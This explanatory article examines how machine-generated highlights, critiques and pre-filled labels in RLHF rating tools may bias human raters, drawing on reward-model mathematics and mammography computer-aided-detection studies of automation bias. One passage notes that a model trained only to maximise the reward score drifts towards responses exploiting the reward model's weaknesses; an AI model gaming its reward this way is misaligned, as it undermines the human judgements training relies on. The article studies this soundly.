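# How machine-generated highlights in review interfaces steer human feedback

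## Human feedback, reward models and the cues shown to raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A person scores a language model's answer or picks the better of two, and the developer uses many of these judgements to adjust the model. The method became prominent with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and companies still pay people to make these judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on outside platforms do to improve its models.

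The people who do these jobs are raters, and they work in a software tool. The simplest tools show only a question and some answers. Increasingly, the tool also shows something that another model prepared beforehand, such as a coloured passage, a suggested label or a list of alleged faults. A cue is anything of this kind that a rater sees before judging. A highlight is a cue that points to a place in the text, and the highlighter is the model that decides which passages to mark. Cues can help a rater notice an error, but they can also influence the rater's judgement in ways nobody intended. Radiologists have worked with a similar arrangement since 1998.

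### One comparison, from screen to training

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The record of that choice is a preference label, and it doesn't include the rater's reason. The rater may have cared about the right name, liked the polite caveat, or assumed the longer answer was better.

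Rating interfaces differ in how many responses they show at once. Anthropic's early tool put two responses side by side and asked for the better one. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time. The developers then broke each ranking into pairs. Four responses give six pairs and nine give thirty-six, so a rater produces many labels while looking at the same screen.

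No developer can ask a person about every answer a model produces during training. So the developer builds a stand-in, the reward model, which takes a question and a response and returns a single number. Usually it is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts the next word removed and a layer that outputs a score in its place. The developer fits it to the preference labels under an assumption that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952: the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

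P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If the reward model gives GPT-4's answer in the South African pair a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.82. The model therefore predicts that about 82 raters in 100 would pick GPT-4's answer. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A reward score has no meaning by itself, as Liu and colleagues stress.

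Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. When a rater picks GPT-4's answer, to which the model assigned a probability of 0.82, the label raises the difference in proportion to 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, while a pick for the Zuma answer lowers it in proportion to 0.82. With 82 picks for GPT-4's answer and 18 for the Zuma answer, these effects cancel and the difference stays at 1.5. The formula thus allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes, but it has no term for the screen they were looking at. Anything that shifts the share of picks therefore shifts the scores too, whether or not the responses differ in quality.

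In the last step the developer trains another model to write responses that score well. That model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chasing the score alone tends to go wrong, since the model being trained can drift towards odd responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual remedy is to maximise

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

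where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved, and τ sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model without repairing it. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimisation, but the labels are the same and so is the comparison behind them.

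According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run this sequence only once; developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. They also replace some human raters with language models. This AI feedback scales well but may carry over the judging model's biases. Machine-generated cues fall between human and AI feedback, since a person still gives the label, but after seeing a machine's work.

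### What a tool can add before the pick

Cues differ a good deal in how much of the judgement they leave to the rater. Retrieved evidence (search results or quotations from web pages) leaves most of it, because the rater still has to decide whether the evidence supports the response.

Highlights also direct the rater's attention to places that a person or program has chosen. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing long answers. The tool splits each response into short factual claims and fades those that seem less relevant to the question. It also draws links between similar claims in the two responses and lights up the linked claims when the rater moves the pointer over them. Other highlighters give more specific help by marking suspected errors instead of relevance.

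A written criticism gives the reviewer an argument as well as a location. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's critic model for code, which quotes a piece of the answer and attaches a comment on what is wrong with it. In one arrangement, reviewers opened a form that already held the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Reviewers often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added a problem of their own.

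The most direct cues give the rater the answer. A pre-selected label fills in the form, so the rater only has to leave it unchanged. A verdict such as "inaccurate" does nearly the same, and a confidence score indicates how much to trust it.

One system can produce most of these cues at once. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built at Google DeepMind for raters who check whether single sentences written by Gemini are true. The assistant breaks each sentence into claims, searches the web for each claim, selects quotations, writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common rating as the verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. A designer can show raters all of this output or only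 some of it, such as the quotations without the verdict.

### Why developers add them

Part of the reason is length. To compare two long answers, a rater has to read both, remember the first while reading the second, find the differences and weigh them. People skim and forget some of what they read. In an online study with 160 participants, Shi and colleagues found that DxHF raised accuracy by 4.7%, though each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. Accuracy here means agreement with the choices recorded in an existing preference dataset, which is a weaker standard than agreement with checked facts.

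Raters also miss errors, including important ones. Working alone, raters in the DeepMind study judged 75.1% of sentences correctly. A majority vote of several raters was correct on 80.6%, and the AI rater on 87.7%. The researchers had screened these crowd workers for general competence, not fact-checking skill, so the gap would probably be smaller with specialists. Still, a developer who sees this gap will want to show raters the AI's findings.

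At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers from the company's own training data that a first rater had called "flawless". They ran the critic on these answers and sent the ones where it reported a problem to reviewers who could read the criticism. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The difference is suggestive, but the critic had picked out suspicious answers, which would be expected to have more real faults, and the reviewers had also just read an argument that the answer was bad. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

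Cues can also save money by shortening reviews. Contractors in the same OpenAI project took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, relaying a Business Insider report from June 2026, describes a project in which nearly 1,000 software engineers gave feedback on Anthropic's coding tool. Two of them said they earned $280 for a task of about an hour. At those rates, a cue that saves a few minutes per task quickly recovers its cost. In a video-labelling experiment in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), pre-filled labels cut the mean time per video from 190 to 146 seconds.

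Speed and quality need not conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, compared preference labels produced in several ways with a trusted set of human labels. People working with a language model agreed with the trusted labels more often than people working without one. The gap was largest on questions with a definite answer, where a model with search tools can check facts.

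The case for cues is good, but they may change the kind of mistake that ends up in the data. When raters err independently, some of their mistakes cancel out, which is why the majority vote did better than the average individual. A cue that every rater sees pushes them all in the same direction, and a majority vote won't correct for that. McAleese and colleagues note that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in labels may make the trained model worse. They did not test this because running the whole training process with and without criticisms would have cost too much. Instead, they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models.

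### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening has longer experience with software that marks material for a person to judge. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software examines a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and marks regions that might contain cancer. The human reader, usually a radiologist, decides what each marked region is and whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a typical procedure in which the reader first interprets the image unaided, then switches on the marks, checks for anything overlooked and revises the decision if necessary. In American law, the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) likewise defines these products as devices that direct the clinician's attention to parts of an image. It states that they do not replace the radiologist's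 review, and it puts software for diagnosis and for sorting urgent cases in separate categories.

Developers tuned the software to favor false marks over missed cancers. One widely used product reportedly marked up to 90% of cancers, but in one study it made about two marks per case, although most screened women have no cancer. The reasoning was that a false mark only makes the reader look again, while a missed cancer goes untreated until somebody finds it later. False recalls also cause anxiety, needless biopsies and expense, but Alberdi and colleagues rank a missed cancer as the more severe failure. However, several studies found that readers became worse at detecting the cancers that the software missed.

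Judging text closely resembles reading medical images, but the parallel is imperfect. A biopsy can settle whether a marked region was cancer, but many preference labels can't be checked this way, and two careful raters may disagree without either being wrong.

### The four cases

Whether a cue helps depends on whether there was an error to find and whether the machine pointed to it. The resulting four cases apply to both mammograms and text.

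| | Machine marks it | Machine leaves it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Real error (or cancer) | The mark can help the person catch it. | The person may miss what they would have caught alone (omission). |
| Clean passage (or normal image) | The person may see a fault where there is none (commission). | The person may pass it correctly, with less effort. |

Sensitivity (top row) is the share of real errors that the rater catches, and specificity (bottom row) is the share of clean cases that the rater passes. A rater who marks every case as an error has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so neither figure means much without the other.

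Omission and commission are the two forms of automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues drew the distinction in 1998, in a study of pilots in simulated flights. A rater who overlooks an unmarked error has committed an omission only if the missing mark was the reason, and raters also overlook many errors when no machine is involved. To show either form of bias, a researcher therefore needs to know how people do on the same material without the cue. The same baseline is needed to show over-reliance, which means doing worse than unaided when the machine is wrong. Its opposite, under-reliance, is failing to use the machine when it is right.

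A rise in the total number of errors caught can hide a drop among those the highlighter misses. Suppose a batch of responses contains 100 real errors, the highlighter marks 80 of them, and raters working without highlights catch 60% of both the marked and the unmarked errors, or 60 in total. With highlights, raters catch 75% of the marked errors (60) and 40% of the unmarked ones (8). The total rises to 68, but raters now miss 12 of the 20 unmarked errors, up from 8. If the highlighter marks only errors that raters would have caught anyway, there is no gain on the marked errors to offset the loss on the unmarked ones.

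The table is a little harder to apply to text. A mammogram study can count a whole image as one case, but a long response may contain a marked error, an unmarked error and several false marks. Relevance highlights like those in DxHF don't mark anything as wrong, but a decisive mistake in a faded claim is much like an unmarked error.

Someone who runs a feedback tool has to decide whether to show cues, which kinds to show, and whether to show them before or after the rater forms a first opinion. Anyone who trains a model on the labels has to find out how the cues affected them, which is hard to do afterwards because a preference label records only the choice. They can separate the rater's opinion from the influence of the cues only if the tool also logged what was on the screen and some raters judged the same responses without cues.

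## What mammography reader studies found about marked and unmarked cancers

In a British trial of CAD, every reader judged every mammogram both with the software's marks and without them, which provided a baseline for comparison. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, found that the marks made no difference on average. Later work on the same trial suggests that with the software, readers did slightly better on the cancers it marked, but worse by a larger margin on the ones it missed.

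### A trial with no average effect

The organisers wanted to know whether less qualified staff, helped by CAD, could replace a radiologist as the second person to read each mammogram. They recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers (who normally take the X-rays but had also trained to interpret them) and five breast clinicians. Each person read 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Screening had caught 40 of these. The other 20 were interval cancers, found between screening rounds, which a panel had classified as misses after reviewing the earlier mammograms.

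The software, R2 ImageChecker, put its marks on a paper copy of the mammogram. The organisers told readers to study the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. Each reader took the sessions in a random order, with at least a week between the two sessions with the same set.

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without marks. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without marks and 81% to 87% with them. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second experiment that favoured the software. Each of its 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, but the confidence interval for the difference was −0.3 to 6.4 percentage points, so even this gain could be due to chance. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the software made too many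 false marks and did poorly on subtle cancers, and that a mark doesn't help a reader decide what the marked region is.

An average effect of zero could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that gains on some cases cancelled losses on others. To find out which, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) obtained the trial's raw data for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. About 28% of the time, a reader made different decisions about the same case in the two sessions. That proves little by itself, since experts often change their minds on a second viewing, but the changes followed a pattern. When readers had been unsure about a normal case without CAD, they tended to move closer to the correct decision with it. Some drift like this would appear on any second reading, because readers pass most normal cases. However, cancers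 showed no matching drift towards recall, and the researchers suspected that readers were taking the absence of marks as reassurance.

### Cancers that the software missed

If a blank printout reassures readers, it should do the most harm when the woman has cancer. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to study this. So Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, and chose them so that CAD failed on 20 of the cancers. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of those 20 and nothing on the other nine.

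Twenty readers from the original trial read this set with CAD. The researchers didn't tell them that the software would do worse than before, and kept the set otherwise similar to the earlier ones to hide this. Some readers seem not to have noticed. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because they noticed fewer distracting ones.

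These readers caught 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. To check whether the new cases were harder, the researchers gave the same set to 19 other readers without CAD, who caught 68%. The table gives the share of correct decisions, meaning recall for a cancer and no recall for a normal case.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD |
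|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD did worse on all three kinds of cancer, though the difference was not statistically significant for correctly marked cancers. It was significant for the other two kinds. Readers with CAD did better on normal cases. The paper reported an average specificity of 90% with CAD and 86% without (its table implies slightly higher figures for both groups). That difference was not significant overall, but it was for normal cases without marks.

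Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers reviewed all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and several said they couldn't find some of them even with a magnifying glass. The researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible and repeated the analysis on the other 24. Overall sensitivity was now 61% with CAD and 73% without, compared with 33% and 54% for unmarked cancers and 55% and 67% for wrongly marked ones. All of these differences were still significant. However, four of the six excluded cancers had been unmarked, which left only five unmarked cancers in the analysis.

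A more serious problem is that different people read with and without CAD. The researchers added the second group later, so they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. If the readers in the CAD group were just more reluctant to recall anyone, they would miss more cancers of every kind and wrongly recall fewer healthy women, which is the pattern in the table.

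The odds of recall (the share of decisions to recall divided by the share not to) give a rough check on this. For correctly marked cancers, the odds fell by 53%, from 9 (90/10) without CAD to about 4.3 (81/19) with it. They fell by between 42% and 53% for wrongly marked cancers and both kinds of normal case, and by 69% for unmarked cancers. A general reluctance to recall could therefore explain most of the table, but not the full drop for unmarked cancers. Excluding the six probably invisible cancers reduces that drop to 58%, which is not much larger than the others.

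CAD may have caused the reluctance. In the trial's three sets of cases, at most a quarter of the unmarked mammograms showed cancer, compared with a third in the new set. Readers who had learned from the trial that a blank printout usually meant no cancer would have relied on it too much in the new set. This explanation is plausible, but comparing different people can't establish it.

The study's mix of cases was unusual, since cancer is present in fewer than 1% of mammograms in ordinary screening. Alberdi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which readers' accuracy in tests correlated only weakly with their accuracy at work. The unusual mix makes it hard to estimate how large the effect would be in a clinic, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, because both saw the same cases.

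### The same readers with and without marks

In a Seattle study, Stephen Taplin and colleagues asked 19 radiologists to read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Two thirds of the mammograms came from women who developed breast cancer within two years. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reported in December 2006 that, among cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists identified 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, so CAD again had no overall effect.

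The effect of CAD on sensitivity for visible masses depended on whether the software had marked them. For marked masses, sensitivity went from 82.7% without CAD to 83.1% with it. For unmarked masses, it fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. The same people read in both conditions, so a cautious group of readers can't explain the difference. Greater caution during the CAD sessions doesn't easily explain it either, since that should have lowered sensitivity for the marked masses too. Taplin suggested that the radiologists may have deferred to the software over their own judgement.

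With CAD, the radiologists found 83.1% of the marked masses and 30.1% of the unmarked ones. Most of that gap was also present when they read without CAD, so the marks can't account for most of it.

The British trial also allows a finer-scale comparison within readers. Its readers had drawn the position of each suspicious spot on a paper form and rated it from 1 to 5. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008, *CAD in mammography*) matched these drawings to the software's marks and to the true position of each cancer. They focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall.

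If a woman has cancer in one place and the reader recalls her because of a harmless spot somewhere else, the trial counts the decision as correct. This happened in about 13.5% of recalls, 196 times with CAD and 196 without. A feedback tool that records only the rater's choice also can't show whether the rater made it for the right reason.

The 45 cancers had 82 visible features, and the software correctly marked 48 of them. Readers rated these 48 as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often with CAD than without. They rated the other 34 as suspicious 3.7 points less often. The average effect over all 82 features was therefore

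(48 × 2.02 − 34 × 3.72) / 82 ≈ −0.36 percentage points

which matches the figure the researchers report for all features together and is too small to distinguish from zero. The trial's null result doesn't require readers to have ignored the marks.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the share of features the software would have to mark for the gain to offset the loss. If that share is p, the two balance when 2.02p = 3.72(1 − p), so p is about 65%. The Seattle figures put the balance at about 95%, because the gain on marked masses there was only 0.4 points. Neither percentage would be a safe target for a highlighter, since the estimates are imprecise (the lower confidence bound on the British gain is barely above zero) and people would probably respond differently to software that missed less. Still, a highlighter that finds well over half of the errors could plausibly leave the total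 number caught unchanged, or lower it.

Seeing a false mark on a harmless spot also made readers 12.3 points more likely to note the spot on their form and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. Readers evidently looked at and dismissed many of these spots, as the designers intended, but they did not dismiss all of them. The rise in suspicion was larger than the rise for correctly marked features.

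Some caution is warranted because a single expert decided where the cancers were, the readers had no experience of CAD outside the trial, and Alberdi and colleagues analysed data from only one study of one product. But the effects went in the same direction in the British and Seattle results, and in both the loss on unmarked cancers was larger than the gain on marked ones.

### Better readers and harder cancers

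Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, asked whether the effect of CAD in the British trial depended on who was reading and how hard the cancer was to find. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. If 20 of the 50 readers missed it, its difficulty was 0.4. For each reader they calculated

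discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

also from the readings without CAD. A reader who catches 80% of cancers and passes 85% of normal cases scores 0.65. Someone who recalls women at random scores zero, however many they recall. The trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

Each reader had judged each cancer twice, so the researchers could sort the pairs of decisions. CAD aided a decision if the reader recalled the cancer with CAD but not without it, and hindered the decision if the reader recalled it only without CAD. When the reader was right both times, or wrong both times, the pair adds nothing to the difference. Hence

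P(correct with CAD) − P(correct without CAD) = P(aided) − P(hindered)

Suppose each of 100 cancers is read once with CAD and once without, and the reader is right both times in 70, right only with CAD in 6 ("aided"), right only without it in 4 ("hindered") and wrong both times in 20. Sensitivity is 76% with CAD and 74% without, a net difference of two percentage points, although ten decisions changed. The terms "aided" and "hindered" slightly overstate CAD's influence, because some decisions would change between any two readings. If these chance changes are equally common in both directions, they cancel out when one sensitivity is subtracted from the other.

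The researchers used logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the net effect for different combinations of reader ability and cancer difficulty. They used a stepwise procedure to choose the terms of the equations from the data. They then plotted the estimates and used the places where the effect changed direction to divide the readers and the cancers into groups. For the 44 less discriminating readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the six most discriminating readers.

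The second result is striking but comes from a small part of the data. Six readers and 15 cancers give at most 90 pairs of decisions, so a fall of 14.5 points is about 13 decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing the estimates and then checked the groups against the same data, which tends to make differences look larger and more certain than they are.

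Luck could also have contributed, because some of the six probably scored high without CAD partly by chance and would have done less well in another session whatever was on the printout. The researchers thought this effect, regression towards the mean, was unlikely to matter much, because ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, so that is weak evidence against it. However, the six readers' sensitivity on the hard cancers fell from about 40% to about 26%, below the 29% that the other 44 had managed without CAD. Regression towards the mean should have brought the six closer to the others, but it wouldn't normally take them below.

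The 2008 analysis had dealt with this problem by calculating ability from both sets of readings, and it too found a loss among the most effective 10% to 20% of readers. Oddly, the loss was on features that the software had marked correctly. The researchers suggest that strong readers may have found the marks distracting, or may have learned from the many false marks to discount a mark on a doubtful spot. Both analyses use the same trial, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they give a reason to test the effect of highlights on the best raters separately, but they don't yet justify assuming that those raters will be harmed.

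In the 2013 paper, the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. (Another table in the paper counts 45 correctly marked cancers in total, not 41, so these numbers are approximate.) All 50 readers had caught 18 of the 60 cancers without help. Many of the software's correct marks were therefore on cancers that readers didn't need help finding, and it missed most of the ones where they did. Its overall sensitivity doesn't show this difference, and the overall hit rate of a text highlighter wouldn't either.

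### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Readers can also ignore correct marks. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) tested eight radiologists on 300 cases, 66 of which contained a cancer missed in practice. CAD raised sensitivity by 9.9% and the number of recalls by 12.1%, but the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks that could have helped them.

According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, the software correctly marked an average of 13 malignant lesions that a radiologist had overlooked without CAD. The radiologist accepted 3.75 of these marks and ignored 9.25, or 71%. This percentage leaves out correct marks on lesions that the radiologist had already found, so it covers only the marks that could have changed a decision. Radiologists had already looked at those mammograms once without seeing anything worth a recall.

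Readers have good reason to be sceptical of the marks, because the software made 0.6 false marks per image and, in ordinary screening, few of its correct marks would fall on a cancer the reader had missed. According to Health Imaging, the researchers estimated that a radiologist who recognises a third of the correct marks might have to read several thousand mammograms before finding CAD useful. Less experienced radiologists relied on the software more, ignored fewer correct marks and got more help from it. This fits the gain among the less discriminating readers in Britain, though experience is not the same as discriminating ability.

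The same reader can therefore both over-rely and under-rely on the marks. They may dismiss a correct mark because most marks are false, and also trust an unmarked area because most unmarked areas are harmless. Training raters to be more sceptical of highlights would address only false marks, and might lead them to dismiss more correct ones.

CAD sometimes helps radiologists find considerably more cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it, although the software had marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cases. The recall rate for women without cancer also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more of these women.

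With CAD, the odds of recall rose by a factor of about 1.5 both for women with cancer and for women without it. The radiologists might have produced the same totals by becoming more willing to recall everyone, without getting better at telling the two groups apart. In the 2004 experiment, readers with CAD recalled fewer women in both groups, so the shift can go in either direction.

### Why marked cancers are recalled more often

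The influence of marks can look far larger than it is when there is no comparison with unaided reading. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) studied a later version of ImageChecker that drew larger marks when it calculated a higher probability of cancer. Eight readers used it on about 10,000 mammograms from 1996, including 315 from women whose cancer was diagnosed either at that screening or years later. Readers recalled 82% of the cancers with a mark in the right place (97 of 119) and 15% of the others (29 of 193).

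The software looks for many of the same visible signs as the readers, so when a cancer is conspicuous, the software is likely to mark it and readers are likely to recall it. In this set, the software had correctly marked 94% of the cancers that doctors caught in 1996 but only 17% of those found later, many of which would have been faint or invisible at the time. The higher recall of marked cancers therefore doesn't show that a mark makes readers five times as likely to recall a cancer.

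The mix of cancers in each group could account for most of the gap in recall, even if the marks had no effect. The correctly marked group contained 80 cancers caught in 1996 and 39 later ones, while the other group contained 5 and 188. If readers had ignored the marks and recalled 95% of the cancers caught in 1996 and 20% of the later ones, they would have recalled about 84 of the 119 cancers in the first group (70%) and 42 of the 193 in the second (22%). These rates are invented, but they reproduce the real total of 126 recalls and most of the gap between the groups. The actual gap was somewhat wider, which may be due to the marks or to differences in visibility among the cancers within each group.

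The results on mark size have the same weakness. Readers recalled 94% of cancerous masses with large marks and 71% of those with small ones. Among normal cases with marks for masses, they recalled 10% when the largest mark was large and 5% when it was small. Large marks may have made readers more suspicious, or the tissue under them may have already looked more suspicious. Gilbert and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a mark and the size of the tumour, but a small tumour can look more suspicious than a large one. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the mark from that of the cancer's appearance, and that a proper test would need readers to reread the whole set with marks of a single size.

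In studies that compare CAD with unaided reading, a reader using CAD goes back to the mammogram after seeing the marks. This second look might reveal a cancer even if the software had marked nothing. To measure the effect of the marks themselves, researchers would need a comparison group that looks at each mammogram twice without them.

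## Routine screening and newer AI tools

CAD became routine in American breast screening before there was good evidence that it helped. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised what it paid for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives these figures and puts the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year. Because some clinics adopted the software years before others, researchers could study its effect on real patients, among whom cancer is rare and a missed case can cause harm.

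### CAD in American clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led two of the large comparisons. The first, from 2007, covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. Yee (2011) recounts in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that Fenton's team found interpretation less accurate with CAD and detection of invasive cancer no different. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the mammograms read with CAD included only 156 from women with cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

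The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before CAD and 4.20 after), but the share that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 28% to 37%. DCIS is an early, often slow-growing cancer confined to the milk ducts. It is often accompanied by calcifications, specks of calcium that CAD is good at marking. A text highlighter that is best at spotting minor faults could similarly raise the share of minor faults among the errors raters report, without changing the total they find.

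The second study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. After adjustment for differences such as age and breast density, the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman were 13% lower with CAD. Sensitivity to invasive cancer was about the same (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.24).

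The unadjusted figures look worse. According to Yee, the facilities found 2.8 invasive cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting CAD and 2.3 after. But that rate also depends on how many of the screened women have cancer, which can change from one period to the next. Sensitivity is a fairer measure because it counts only women with cancer.

Lehman and colleagues then studied digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film by the end of their study. Between 2003 and 2009, radiologists in the study read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the result, so inexperience with CAD doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

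Some of the 271 radiologists always used CAD and some never did, so the two groups might have differed in skill. But 107 of them read mammograms both ways, often because they worked at one site with CAD and another without. Among these radiologists, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

That is a large drop, and it comes from the comparison that best controls for skill, but the estimate is uncertain. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these mammograms as in the whole study, they included about 230 cancers, and a six-point difference is about 15 of them. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and they point out that radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult mammograms. The sites may also have differed in other ways.

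### What clinical records can and cannot show

The American studies provide their strongest evidence on CAD's overall effect. In the full Lehman comparison, the upper confidence limit for sensitivity corresponds to a gain of about one percentage point. Unless the adjustments missed something important, CAD as radiologists used it did not help them find many more cancers.

The records are much weaker evidence about why. They show whether a clinic or a radiologist was using CAD, but not where the software put its marks, so they can't show whether radiologists caught more of the marked cancers and fewer of the unmarked ones, as in the reader studies. The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists fits that pattern, but it could also have arisen if they tended to use CAD at sites with harder cases.

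Missed cancers are also hard to count. A cancer counted as missed only if a doctor diagnosed it within a year and before the next screening. DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so when a radiologist overlooks it, it often goes uncounted. This is probably why measured sensitivity in readings with CAD was about 93% for DCIS but 82% for invasive cancer. Software that helps radiologists find more DCIS can therefore raise measured sensitivity without helping them find more invasive cancers. Preference data has a similar gap because the labels don't reflect errors that no rater notices.

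In a controlled test on digital mammograms, computer-aided detection (CAD) had almost no effect on radiologists' accuracy. In *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014) gave 14 radiologists 300 cases with one CAD product, and 15 radiologists a different 300 with another. Half of the cases in each set were cancers. With the first product, average sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% and specificity fell from 89% to 87%. The results for the second were almost the same, and none of the differences was significant. In *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, Yee (2014) reports that the radiologists left their cancer rating unchanged in about 98% of cases.

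The first product detected 75% of the cancers, while the average radiologist caught 49% unaided. Of every 100 cancers, the software therefore detected at least 26 that the average radiologist missed, yet sensitivity rose by only two points. The radiologists evidently dismissed most of the marks that could have helped them, as those in the Nishikawa study did.

The same test could easily have missed a drop in detection of cancers that CAD did not mark. Each radiologist recorded a judgement without CAD and then reconsidered it with the marks. Someone who has just written down a suspicion is unlikely to withdraw it merely because the software did not mark that spot. The result is therefore weak evidence about tools that show their marks from the start.

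### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

Newer tools use deep learning, in which a neural network learns the signs of cancer from large collections of images. They are more accurate than the older products, so they should leave fewer cancers unmarked, but they may also make readers less inclined to check.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how readers respond when such a tool is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

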